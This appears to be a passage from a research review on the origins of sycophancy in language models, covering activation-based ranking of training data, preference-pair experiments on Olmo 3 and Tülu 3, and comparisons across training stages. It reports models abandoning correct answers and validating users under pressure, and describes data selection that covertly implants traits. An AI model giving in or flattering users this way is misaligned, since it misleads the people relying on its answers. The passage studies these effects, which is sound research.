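All of these methods assume that the direction represents the same thing in the training data as in the examples used to build it. If a supposed sycophancy direction also tracks a cheerful tone, the top of the ranking will be full of cheerful text. A researcher who expects sycophancy there may read the cheerfulness as confirmation, which would make the argument circular.

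In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) built directions for three models from 450 opinion questions with two options. In each question, someone gives a short biography, states an opinion and asks whether the model agrees. Each direction is the average difference between the model's activations at the answer letter that matches the person's opinion and those at the other letter. The researchers then used these directions to score ordinary training data, including long answers with no options.

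For Olmo 3, the dataset with the highest average score consists of mathematics problems about fictional people. In a typical example, a farmer called Mr. Johnson doubts a news report about the weight of cattle and weighs his own herd to check it. The response contains only the arithmetic. For Tülu 3, another open model from the Allen Institute, the top dataset is similar and includes a problem about a Mr. Johnson who takes his children to the swimming pool. For a third model, SmolLM3, the top dataset contains summaries. In one of them, the assistant reports that someone called Michael "is pleased with the progress and agrees", without expressing agreement itself.

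Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring data tend to involve named people and words such as "glad" and "fun", while low-scoring data are drier. The opinion questions also begin with a named person. Since both answers to a question follow the same biography, subtracting one from the other should cancel the direct effect of the name. But the remaining difference may still encode something like "fits the person described above", and a solution to a problem about Mr. Johnson also fits the person described above it.

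The direction also seems to track the word "Agree". When Yang and colleagues added a large multiple of it to the activations, the models leaned towards answering "Agree" even when the user's stated opinion called for "Disagree". Training responses of only one or two tokens could also receive extreme scores regardless of their content.

Odd examples at the top of a ranking don't prove that the direction is wrong, because mathematics problems about fictional people could make a model more sycophantic for reasons readers can't see. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't prove causation, and they did not retrain a model without the high-scoring datasets.

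Adding the direction made free-form answers clearly more sycophantic in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, though hardly at all in Olmo 3. Random directions of the same size had no clear effect, which rules out that any large disturbance would do the same. The direction could still represent warmth rather than sycophancy, because a warmer reply to someone seeking praise for a bad wedding toast would also get a higher sycophancy score. A second direction, built from different questions, was nearly parallel to the first (cosine between 0.89 and 0.96). But those questions also paired a biography with an opinion, so the two directions could share any bias that comes from the format.

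*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) gives a similar warning about persona vectors. It compares two ways of writing training documents that teach a model a false fact. Of eight trait directions, only sycophancy separated the two kinds of documents for all seven facts tested. The directions had perfectly separated held-out examples of each trait, but the paper still describes sycophancy as the hardest signal to interpret and one that probably would not appear in documents written another way.

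### Controls for tone and format

One control is to build a second direction from a different kind of material, such as free-form replies to users who dispute a fact, and check whether it ranks the training data in the same order. If the two rankings differ widely, at least one of them depends on the format of the material used to build its direction.

A second control uses matched replies. Take conversations in which the parent says that Mercury has the shortest day, and others in which the parent correctly says Jupiter. For each, write one reply that accepts the claim and one that disputes it, in warm and curt versions of the same length. With $s$ as the average projection of each group of replies, compute

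$$\big[s(\text{accept, wrong}) - s(\text{dispute, wrong})\big] - \big[s(\text{accept, right}) - s(\text{dispute, right})\big]$$

A direction that tracks agreement in general gives about zero, because it favours acceptance equally in both cases. A direction that tracks only warmth also gives about zero, because each group contains equal numbers of warm and curt replies. A direction for sycophantic agreement should give a clearly positive result. Comparing the warm replies with the curt ones would show how much tone affects the score.

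The strongest control is to retrain three times: without the top-ranked examples, without an equal number chosen at random, and without an equal number ranked highest by a direction for warmth. The retrained models should be tested on questions in a different format from those that produced the original direction. If removing warm examples reduces sycophancy just as much, the result gives no evidence that the original ranking found anything more specific than warmth. These runs are expensive, and in Rosser and Lee's project, retraining took more time and money than all the scoring.

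## Sycophancy from preference data with no sycophantic examples

Ranking training examples works best when a few of them stand out, but Blank and colleagues found a case where none seem to. Part of Olmo 3's preference data makes a model much more likely to abandon correct answers. Retraining tests leave little doubt that the data are the cause, even though hardly any of the preference pairs contain sycophancy.

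### The test and the data

Blank and colleagues' test uses questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. The user's eleven objections range from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately", and none of them proposes another answer. A model's rate of sycophantic agreement is its average across all eleven objections.

Every model in the comparison answers the same 1,000 questions. Blank and colleagues ran 49 models on all 14,042 test questions, found 1,032 that every model answered correctly, and sampled 1,000 of those. The questions are easy enough that even a model with 0.6 billion parameters answers them correctly.

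The preference data for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct have three parts:

- In about 125,000 pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. Nobody compared the two responses, because the developers assumed the larger model's would usually be better.
- In another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the winner and the loser from responses by a pool of 23 open models.
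- The last 10,000 pairs are conversations with several turns.

Blank and colleagues tested the released versions of Olmo 3 and trained new ones on parts of the data.

| Training | Correct answers given up |
|---|---|
| SFT | 12.5% |
| SFT, then DPO on all the pairs | 31.6% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 33.0% |
| SFT, then DPO on the GPT-judged pairs only | 21.1% |
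| SFT, then DPO on the strong-over-weak pairs only | 38.1% |
| The same pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |

The paper's main text gives 35% for the strong-over-weak pairs, while its appendix table gives 38.1%. The appendix also shows that 10% of this model's second answers were unreadable. Even if the model had kept its correct answer in all of those cases, the rate would be about 32%, far above the starting rate of 12.5%.

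Reversing the labels does not fix the problem, because it teaches the model to prefer the weak model's responses. The trained model's accuracy on all of MMLU fell from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because many of its answers were so long that they hit the length limit before naming an option.

### Learning from a difference

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) used bold section headings to test the idea behind building strong-over-weak pairs. The starting model, a small Llama, wrote an average of 5.9 bold sections per response. Training it to imitate responses with three sections lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that favored a response with three sections over one with two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. With the labels reversed, DPO lowered the average to 1.1. DPO had taught the model to move in the direction of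 the difference between the two responses, far beyond either of them.

The same thing happens with general ability. When Ettinger and colleagues trained an early reasoning version of Olmo 3 to imitate Qwen3-32B's responses, its average benchmark score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. Using DPO instead, with those responses paired with Qwen3-0.6B's, raised it to 72.9. This makes the method attractive to developers, since it can improve a model even when imitating the better teacher no longer helps.

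If DPO exaggerates the differences between two teacher models, it may also exaggerate a difference in sycophancy. Under the eleven objections, Qwen3-32B abandons 13.6% of its correct answers, while Qwen3-0.6B abandons only 0.6%.

Blank and colleagues checked whether the contrast matters by training the SFT model to imitate the chosen responses alone. Its rate rose to 21.3%, an increase a little less than half as large as the one from DPO. The learning rate was five times as high as in the DPO run, so gentler training is unlikely to explain the smaller effect. But imitation still accounts for a good part of the increase, so the contrast isn't the whole explanation.

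They also tried six other training objectives that use both chosen and rejected responses, and all six produced rates between 32% and 45%, at or above DPO's. The highest rate, from an objective called APO-Down, is unreliable because almost half of that model's second answers were unreadable. The other five still show that the effect isn't specific to DPO's formula.

### Why the teachers' rates should matter

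Suppose model $C$ writes every chosen response and model $R$ every rejected one. Given two unlabelled responses $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt, the probability that $a$ is the chosen one is

$$\frac{p_C(a)\,p_R(b)}{p_C(a)\,p_R(b)+p_C(b)\,p_R(a)} = \sigma\left(\ln\frac{p_C(a)}{p_R(a)} - \ln\frac{p_C(b)}{p_R(b)}\right)$$

where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the two models give to a response. The right-hand side has the Bradley–Terry form, so the reward that best fits the labels is $\ln(p_C(y)/p_R(y))$, plus a constant for each prompt. DPO's implicit reward moves towards this quantity. Accuracy and helpfulness don't appear in it. A response earns a high reward simply because the chosen model is more likely to write it than the rejected model is.

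Blank and colleagues approximate the reward for giving in by treating all replies that abandon a correct answer as a single outcome. If $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the two teachers' rates of sycophantic agreement, that reward is about $\ln(s_C/s_R)$. For the Qwen3 pair it is $\ln(13.6/0.6)$, or 3.1, while the reward for keeping the correct answer is $\ln(86.4/99.4)$, or −0.14. The reward would therefore favour sycophancy by more than 3 points.

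The training prompts almost never include users objecting to correct answers, so that calculation is not enough on its own. The labels determine the best reward only for prompts in the data. The theory therefore also requires the student to learn a general difference between its teachers and apply it in a situation where the training data never compares them.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, explain why a single pair of teachers transmits such differences so consistently. Take any trait that a response either has or lacks, and guess that the response with the trait is the chosen one, tossing a coin when both or neither have it. The guess is right with probability

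$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\,|p_C-p_R|$$

where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are now the shares of each teacher's responses that have the trait. If 60% of one teacher's responses use bullet points and 20% of the other's do, bullet points alone predict the label 70% of the time. Adding more pairs doesn't wash this out, because every pair repeats the same contrast. With a pool of teachers, the model that uses more bullet points is sometimes on the chosen side and sometimes on the rejected side, which weakens the pattern.

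On a different set of prompts, Curci and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B wrote a longer response than Qwen3-0.6B in 81% of pairs. They did not test sycophancy, but their result is consistent with the lower rate from the GPT-judged pairs. It also shows that the student could be learning many other things from the pairs, such as to write longer responses.

### Fifteen new pairs of teachers

To test the relation, Blank and colleagues had nine models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families answer the same prompts. They then trained 15 new students, each on a different pairing of chosen and rejected teachers from the same family. The log-ratio $\ln(s_C/s_R)$ accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the students' rates of sycophantic agreement ($R^2 = 0.76$). The GPT-judged data also fitted the line when the researchers averaged the rates of all the models on the chosen side and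 on the rejected side, weighting each model by the number of responses it had written.

Much of that fit depends on one teacher, Qwen3-0.6B. The $R^2$, calculated from the rates in the paper's appendix, is 0.77 for all 16 pairings, including the original, but only about 0.18 for the ten that don't involve Qwen3-0.6B. A low figure is not surprising with so few students and a narrower range of log-ratios, but it means the relation is well established only for very large differences between teachers.

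Larger teachers tend to be more sycophantic, so the students may be learning some other difference between large and small models. The exceptions are two families, OLMo 2 and part of Qwen3, where the smaller model is more sycophantic. The student's sycophancy rate before DPO was 12.5%.

| Chosen teacher and its rate | Rejected teacher and its rate | Student's rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, 46.4% | OLMo 2 32B, 27.1% | 17.9% |
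| OLMo 2 32B, 27.1% | OLMo 2 7B, 46.4% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, 6.7% | Qwen3 14B, 5.3% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3 14B, 5.3% | Qwen3 4B, 6.7% | 24.5% |

The OLMo 2 students followed the more sycophantic teacher, even though it was the weaker model. The Qwen3 students did the opposite. The 4B and 14B models differ so little in sycophancy that the theory predicts almost no effect, yet preferring the larger one doubled the student's sycophancy rate and preferring the smaller one halved it. The sign of the log-ratio correctly predicts whether the student's rate rises or falls in 14 of the 16 pairings. The rule that preferring the larger teacher raises the rate is also correct in 14.

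One possible explanation for the other difference is how well the teachers follow instructions. Six of the eleven objections contain an order such as "Correct yourself" or "Try again", and a student that has learned to follow instructions will obey it more often. Qwen3-0.6B's low rate may likewise come from failing to react to the objection rather than from standing by its answers. In an additional test where the user named a particular wrong answer, Qwen3-0.6B switched 59.1% of the time, slightly more often than Qwen3-32B (54.0%).

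### What the pairs contain

Blank and colleagues searched the preference data for direct examples of the assistant abandoning a correct answer. This can only happen in a conversation with several turns, and just 4% of the pairs contain one. They filtered these conversations with a keyword search and an automated check, and found eleven in which the user raises a factual correction. The assistant doesn't abandon a correct answer in any of them. Typically, the user asks for a missing fact and both responses supply it, but the chosen response does so better.

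Preference data with no sycophantic examples could still reward agreement in general. To check this, Blank and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 read all 259,786 pairs without knowing which response was chosen. It judged whether the user's last message took a position and whether that position was true, then rated how strongly each response endorsed it from 0 to 1. Chosen responses scored 0.010 lower on average than rejected ones. The 87% of prompts that take no position pull this difference toward zero, because both responses to them automatically score 0.5.

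The pairs in which only one response endorses the user's position are more informative.

| User's position | Pairs where only one response agrees | Agreeing response chosen |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1,481 | 87.3% |
| Can't be verified | 822 | 49.6% |
| False | 3,761 | 10.6% |

On these prompts, the labels favor agreement when the user is right and correction when the user is wrong, as a developer would want. Based on the human-preference studies, an auditor would expect training on these data to make a model less sycophantic. The figures depend on one automated judge and combine the strong-over-weak pairs with the GPT-judged ones, but a preference this strong is unlikely to be a grading error.

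The strong teacher apparently corrects false claims more often than the weak one, and also backs down more often when a user objects to a correct answer. Although the data clearly show the corrections and contain almost no backing down, the student also became more likely to back down when users objected.

### Filtering and selecting pairs

If a minority of pairs caused the sycophancy, removing them should reduce it. Blank and colleagues ranked the pairs with a version of Xiao and Aranguri's probe-based method, using the change in the model's activations between SFT and DPO on the MMLU conversations. Removing the top 60,000 pairs had little effect on sycophancy, although the method had worked well on harmful compliance.

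Fel and colleagues suspected that the direction was part of the problem, so they built a better one using only the SFT model, by comparing replies that apologise and give in with replies that disagree and hold firm. Adding or subtracting this direction moved the model's sycophancy rate between 0% and 90%. But using it to filter out 30,000 pairs from the training data reduced sycophancy only slightly, though the reduction was statistically significant. The words in the training data that activated it most were similar to those that activated a random direction.

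*Logit-linear selection* approaches the problem from the other side, by choosing the pairs that should produce a trait. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start with a system prompt $s$, a standing instruction that describes the trait. They then measure how much the instruction changes the log-probability of a response:

$$\Delta(x,y) = \log \pi(y\mid x,s) - \log \pi(y\mid x)$$

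Blank and colleagues score each pair by subtracting $\Delta$ for the rejected response from $\Delta$ for the chosen one, then dividing by the combined length of the two responses. A high score means that the instruction increases the model's preference for the chosen response, so training on the pair should have a little of the same effect as the instruction.

The method relies on a language model's log-probabilities being approximately products of two vectors, one for the system prompt and one for the prompt and response together. Almost any response is therefore slightly correlated with any trait, even one unrelated to it in meaning. In an invented example, each of 25,000 selected pairs pushes the model 0.01 units towards a trait and 1 unit in a random direction. The pushes towards the trait add up to 250 units, while the random ones mostly cancel, leaving about 158 units in an arbitrary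 direction. Aden-Ali and colleagues used this kind of selection to make a model answer in Spanish after training on preference data that contained no Spanish.

For sycophancy, Blank and colleagues compared twelve candidate instructions and picked one that tells the model to yield to social pressure and change its answer when someone disputes it. On a separate set of questions, this instruction raised the rate at which the SFT model switched answers from 22.6% to 38.6%. Telling the model that it is "extremely sycophantic" and always agrees with the user raised the rate by only 0.8 points, so a general description of the trait would have been a poor guide to this behaviour.

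They then trained students on the 25,000 highest-scoring strong-over-weak pairs and on 25,000 random ones. With Aden-Ali and colleagues' training settings, the selected pairs raised sycophancy less than 3 points more than the random pairs. With Olmo 3's own settings, there was no difference. Removing the selected pairs from the dataset didn't help either. The method did work on Tulu 2.5, a collection of preference data from other sources, so a faulty implementation or a badly chosen instruction can't explain the failure.

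### Is the signal spread out, or do the filters miss it?

Blank and colleagues conclude that the sycophancy signal is diffuse, with each pair contributing a little. The alternative is that a minority of pairs causes most of the sycophancy and the methods fail to detect those pairs.

The filtering result is weaker evidence for a diffuse signal than it looks, because the dataset has far more pairs than it needs. Students trained on random samples of the strong-over-weak pairs gave up correct answers at these rates:

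| Pairs used | Correct answers given up |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

About 75,000 pairs are thus enough to match DPO on the full dataset. After a filter removes 60,000 of the 260,000 pairs, at least 65,000 strong-over-weak pairs remain, along with most or all of the others. Even a filter that finds pairs of above-average strength could therefore leave sycophancy nearly unchanged. Blank and colleagues infer that one could discard over 70% of the dataset without changing the behaviour, but this holds only if the remaining pairs are strong-over-weak.

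The steady rise in the table is consistent with both explanations. If only one pair in twenty contributed to sycophancy, a random sample of 20,000 would contain about 1,000 of those pairs and a sample of 100,000 about 5,000, so sycophancy would still rise with sample size in much the same way.

Logit-linear selection is the better test, because 25,000 pairs fall on the steep part of the curve, where a concentration of powerful examples should be visible, and none appeared. However, the scores used only the first 20 tokens of each response, so they would miss any later differences between the teachers. Fel and colleagues' filter also had a small success, which suggests that pairs differ somewhat in strength and that better detectors can find some of the difference.

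The strongest reason to think the signal is diffuse is that, in every strong-over-weak pair, the same stronger model wrote the preferred response and the same weaker model wrote the rejected one, so whatever distinguishes the two models is present throughout the data. Nothing in the experiments requires a special subset of pairs, but they show only that a few ways of ranking the pairs failed to isolate one. A more direct test would train separate students, each on pairs from a single domain, such as mathematics, coding or general chat. If each domain raised sycophancy about equally for the same number of pairs, the signal would have to be widespread.

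A method that examines many pairs at once might still detect a diffuse signal. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes one such method, SALVE, which searches for a written instruction that captures what a dataset teaches. SALVE recovered instructions reflecting the hidden trait from preference data picked by logit-linear selection, and sycophancy was one of the traits tested. Those data had been selected to convey the trait, so recovering a trait from Olmo 3's unselected pairs may be harder.

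### How far the finding extends

The effect also appears in a second model. Tülu 3 8B gave up 11.4% of its correct answers after SFT and 7.0% after its official DPO stage, which used responses from a pool of models, judged by GPT-4o. When Blank and colleagues had Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B write new chosen and rejected responses to the same prompts, DPO raised the rate to 27.0%. This is good evidence that the models that write the responses matter, since the prompts and the starting model were unchanged.

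They recommend using chosen and rejected teachers with similar rates of sycophancy, or a judge that selects from many models. The second option protects only partially, as the GPT-judged half of the Olmo 3 data still raised the sycophancy rate from 12.5% to 21.1%.

All the students have 7 or 8 billion parameters and come from these two training pipelines. Fel and colleagues also applied DPO to models with 13 and 32 billion parameters and found that sycophancy increased less in the largest model.

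The test itself is the greater limitation. When the user names a wrong answer instead of just objecting, Olmo 3 gives in 97.5% of the time after SFT and 96.7% after DPO. Its rate had little room to rise, but Tülu 3's did, and it fell from 71.4% to 59.7% after DPO on the strong-over-weak pairs. Blank and colleagues consider objections that name an answer unimportant for their results because models rank in mostly the same order on both kinds of objection. But the same training made Tülu 3 more likely to give in when the user just objected.

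Other tests of Olmo 3 also don't show the large increase from DPO. Yang and colleagues measured a rise of only 3.3 points, from 60.5% to 63.8%, on a benchmark of escalating rebuttals. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that post-training made the Instruct model less likely to abandon moral verdicts they had written into its earlier replies.

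## Which training stage sycophancy comes from

Blank and colleagues' retraining tests show that preference data can make a model more sycophantic, but they don't show that sycophancy usually comes from preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang and colleagues argue that most of it is already present by the end of SFT. In their tests, Olmo 3's sycophancy changes little during DPO, whereas Blank and colleagues found that the same stage more than doubled the model's rate of sycophantic agreement. Much of this conflict comes from differences in the tasks the two studies gave the model.

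### Early evidence

Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published the first large measurements of sycophancy in 2022, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. In their questions, a user gives a short biography, states an opinion and asks whether the model agrees. Larger models, up to 52 billion parameters, matched the user's opinion more often, but the amount of RLHF made little difference, and even models with no RLHF were sycophantic. Perez and colleagues thought this unsurprising, since people on sites such as Reddit often talk to others who share their views.

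*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compares Google's PaLM models on the same questions with Flan-PaLM, the versions given instruction tuning, a form of SFT. Flan-PaLM with 8 billion parameters repeated the user's opinion 26.0% more often than the PaLM model it started from. Repetition also increased with model size, by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters and by another 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion. Flan-PaLM had no preference training, so SFT alone can increase this kind of agreement. Wei and colleagues suspect that the tuning data did not teach the models to distinguish a user's opinions from a user's instructions.

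Wei and colleagues also showed Flan-PaLM models false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest model rejected nearly all of the sums, but the models tended to switch to agreeing when the user claimed to be a mathematics professor and endorsed the sum. The paper reports this test only for Flan-PaLM, so it doesn't show whether instruction tuning was responsible.

More SFT could also reduce sycophancy. Wei and colleagues trained Flan-PaLM for another 1,000 steps, mostly on claims whose truth did not depend on the user's stated opinion. The models then repeated users' opinions up to 10.0% less often, and the larger ones rejected almost all the false sums even when the user endorsed them. The smallest model got worse and accepted every false sum. The researchers did not test true sums, so some of the improvement could come from a general tendency to disagree.

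### Are base models sycophantic?

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist disputed the Anthropic result for base models, which have not gone through SFT or preference training. In the forum post *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), they ran the Anthropic questions about language research on OpenAI's models and measured the average probability of the answer that agrees with the user. Two of the base models, davinci and davinci-002, scored about 54%, where 50% is neutral, and larger base models were no more sycophantic than smaller ones. An OpenAI researcher reported in the comments that the base version of GPT-4 scored 56.7%. Only some of the models with further training, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were clearly sycophantic.

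Commenters proposed several explanations for the difference. One of the Anthropic authors pointed out that the original study had counted how often the agreeing answer was more probable, which could make a slight preference look strong. Nostalgebraist recalculated the results that way, and they hardly changed. Adding the original prompt's closing words, "I believe the best answer is", raised davinci to 56.7% and lowered davinci-002 to 52.6%. Perez also ruled out the possibility that the Anthropic "base" models had already learned to imitate a helpful assistant. The discussion ended without an explanation, but differences in the pre-training text remain plausible.

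The newer base models that Yang and colleagues tested sided with the user's opinion 71–72% of the time, according to a judge that read their answers. In a separate measure, the average probability they gave to the agreeing option after five example questions ranged from 68% to 80%. But recent base models may have seen a good deal of assistant-style text. Olmo 3's mid-training data, for instance, includes Tülu 3's SFT data converted to plain text. A high score for a recent base model therefore doesn't show that ordinary web text is the source of the sycophancy.

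### Three benchmarks at every checkpoint

Yang and colleagues tested every released checkpoint of SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters, from Hugging Face), Olmo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pre-training data are not public. Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 go through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning on checkable answers. SmolLM3 has an extra mid-training stage before SFT, uses APO, a variant of DPO, and ends by merging the result with another checkpoint.

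The first benchmark, SycEval, tests whether a model abandons a correct answer. The original version uses mathematics and medical questions and, as *FIGS* points out, counts justified corrections in its overall sycophancy rate. Yang and colleagues report only the harmful changes, from correct to incorrect. They took 500 school mathematics problems and 500 medical questions, and had GPT-5.5 invent a wrong answer whenever the model's own was right. A rebuttal then asserts that wrong answer plainly, with a claim of expertise, with a false justification, or with a made-up citation. Each of these four versions appears once after the model's answer and once in a fresh conversation, as a note before the question, so a model faces eight rebuttals per question.

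The second benchmark is the set of Anthropic opinion questions on philosophy, politics and language research. It measures how often the model takes the user's side, so the neutral score is 50% rather than zero. Most of these questions have no agreed answer, so siding with the user is not necessarily a mistake.

Yang and colleagues average four scores from ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues' benchmark for social sycophancy: how often the model validates the user's feelings when giving advice, avoids clear guidance, validates people whom a forum judged at fault, and accepts the assumptions in a loaded statement. For base models, they used only coherent responses, which made up 15% to 48% of the total.

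| Benchmark and model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval, Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval, Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions, Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
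| ELEPHANT, SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT, Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine rows, the SFT model scores at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raises the score in four rows, by an average of 4.2 points. Three of those rows are for Olmo 3, which became more sycophantic on every benchmark during DPO, by at most 4 points.

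### What the scores say about each stage

The 92% figure compares levels of sycophancy, so it doesn't measure how much SFT contributed. By the same calculation, Olmo 3's base model has 123% of the DPO model's SycEval score. On the opinion questions, it makes more sense to measure from the neutral point of 50%. Tülu 3's SFT model then has 83% of the DPO model's lean towards the user, and Olmo 3's SFT model has 68% of the final model's lean.

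The changes from one checkpoint to the next are more informative. SFT coincided with the largest change in the ELEPHANT average, raising it by 27 to 35 points relative to the base models, while preference training changed it by between −2.4 and +4.0 points. Some of the increase probably reflects the new format, since the base models completed a plain question-and-answer text and the later models replied in a chat. People who answered the same advice questions validated the user's feelings 19% of the time, compared with 65–84% for the three SFT models. The scorer counts any validation, deserved or not, so SFT may mainly have taught the models an assistant's comforting manner.

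SycEval gives the opposite result for SFT, with lower scores than the base model in all three families. The prompt may explain part of the fall. For base models, the text after a rebuttal ends with the label "Revised Answer:", which strongly suggests that the answer should change. SmolLM3's SFT score was below its base score but more than double the 24.5% it had after mid-training. On the opinion questions, SmolLM3 had already reached 96.1% in mid-training, and its SFT checkpoint scored slightly lower.

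Averages also hide some large effects of preference training. During DPO, Olmo 3 began to validate people judged at fault more often (from 74.0% to 87.6%) and became less direct with them (indirectness rose from 65.8% to 83.9%). But it accepted their framing of the situation less often (down from 87.7% to 70.5%), which partly offsets the other two changes. The average includes only the first of these three scores. If all seven ELEPHANT scores for written responses counted equally, the average would rise by 1.2 points during DPO instead of 4.0.

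Yang and colleagues also asked models for one-word verdicts on pairs of posts that describe the same dispute from opposite sides. Olmo 3 told both sides they were not at fault in 81.1% of pairs after SFT and 87.6% after DPO. Its base model did so in 98.6% of pairs because it gave the same verdict almost every time, so a high score on this test can reflect a habit of choosing one label rather than sycophancy.

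The order of the training stages limits what these comparisons can show. SmolLM3 already sided with the user 91.8% of the time before preference training, which left little room for a rise. Preference training might have produced a similar score by itself if it had come first. One could test this by training the base model directly on the preference pairs, then comparing the base model with versions given SFT alone, preference training alone, and both.

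### A rise after reinforcement learning on checkable answers

The largest increase after SFT came from reinforcement learning on checkable answers, not from human preferences or preference pairs. This stage raised Olmo 3's agreement on the opinion questions from 81.8% to 93.5%. The rise was greatest on political questions, from 75.2% to 93.0%. Tülu 3's agreement rose only 1.5 points at the same stage.

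Yang and colleagues couldn't look for the cause in the training responses, because the release contains only the prompts and rewards. One guess builds on Wei and colleagues' suspicion about instruction tuning. If this stage rewards a model for doing exactly what the prompt says, the model may start to treat a stated opinion as another requirement. Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic experiment offers a different mechanism, in which following suggestions earns rewards because the suggestions in the training prompts are usually right. Neither explanation has been tested directly on Olmo 3, and a single training run can't show whether the rise would recur.

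### Counting exposure to sycophantic data

Yang and colleagues also compared the training data from each stage. They averaged the activations over each response and measured how far the average lay along the direction they had built from opinion questions. A score of zero is the mean of all the data they sampled for that model, so scores for different models aren't comparable.

| | SmolLM3 | Olmo 3 | Tülu 3 |
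|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, SFT responses | +0.025 | +0.052 | +0.014 |
| Average score, chosen responses | +0.025 | +0.066 | +0.001 |
| Chosen minus rejected | +0.025 | +0.020 | +0.021 |
| SFT examples seen in training | 7.2 million | 4.3 million | 1.9 million |
| Preference pairs seen in training | 169,000 | 260,000 | 273,000 |

SFT and preference data score about equally per example, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. In every model family, the four datasets with the highest average scores are SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues infer that SFT exposes a model to far more sycophantic material than preference training does. This inference has several flaws even if the direction tracks sycophancy well, and the mathematics problems among its top-scoring examples give reason to doubt that it does.

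First, the total depends on where zero is set. Olmo 3's pre-training text averages −0.077 over trillions of tokens, so multiplying each stage's average by its volume gives pre-training a huge negative total. That would imply that pre-training strongly reduces sycophancy, yet the base model sides with the user in 72% of its answers on the opinion questions.

Second, an SFT example and a preference pair push the model in different ways. SFT raises the probability of one response. The gradient of the DPO loss for a pair is

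$$-\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. Whatever the two responses have in common tends to cancel in the brackets. Two equally flattering responses therefore teach little about flattery, however high they both score. The factor in front starts at $\beta/2$ and shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly, and each stage has its own learning rate. One pair and one SFT example are not equal doses.

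For preference data, the relevant score is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's. This difference is positive in all three families, with confidence intervals that exclude zero, so the preference pairs favour the direction by Yang and colleagues' measure. But the difference predicts behaviour poorly. It is positive for Tülu 3, whose opinion score rose during DPO while its SycEval score fell.

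The Olmo 3 experiments show that the number of examples in a training stage can be a poor guide to its effect on sycophancy. The SFT checkpoint was trained on 4.3 million examples and gave up 12.5% of its correct answers in Blank and colleagues' test. DPO on 75,000 strong-over-weak pairs, less than 2% as many examples, raised that rate to 31.1%.

Third, the amount of SFT data doesn't settle whether preferences cause sycophancy, because preference-trained models wrote much of that data. Raters' preference for agreement could make one assistant more sycophantic, and its responses could then become SFT examples for the next. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't detect this. Blank and colleagues' imitation run shows that it is possible. They trained the Olmo 3 SFT model to imitate the chosen responses in its preference data, about half of them written by Qwen3-32B, and this also made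 the model more sycophantic. But SFT can increase agreement with opinions without responses from a preference-trained assistant, as it did in Flan-PaLM, whose developers assembled its instruction data mostly from existing academic tasks before ChatGPT came out.

As a preliminary check, Yang and colleagues scored 1,000 pairs of human-written Reddit replies, in which users had preferred one reply to the other. Both replies scored well below the SFT and preference data, but people and models write differently, so this gap is weak evidence about the influence of preferences. Comparing the replies within each pair is better. The preferred reply scored higher about 52% of the time, a very weak lean in the same direction as in the human preference datasets.

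A cleaner test would be to train three copies of the same base model on SFT responses to the same prompts. The first copy would train on responses written by people, the second on responses from a model before its preference training, and the third on responses from that model afterwards. If only the third copy became more sycophantic, SFT would be passing on an effect of preference training.

### Why the two studies of Olmo 3 differ

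Both studies tested the same released checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. The table shows the share of correct answers each model gave up, after SFT and then after DPO.

| Test | Olmo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues, objection names no answer | 12.5% → 31.6% | 11.4% → 7.0% |
| Blank and colleagues, objection names a wrong answer | 97.5% → 96.7% | 71.4% → 61.2% |
| SycEval, mathematics | 46.9% → 53.5% | 27.6% → 23.0% |
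| SycEval, medicine | 86.7% → 82.2% | 79.6% → 69.9% |

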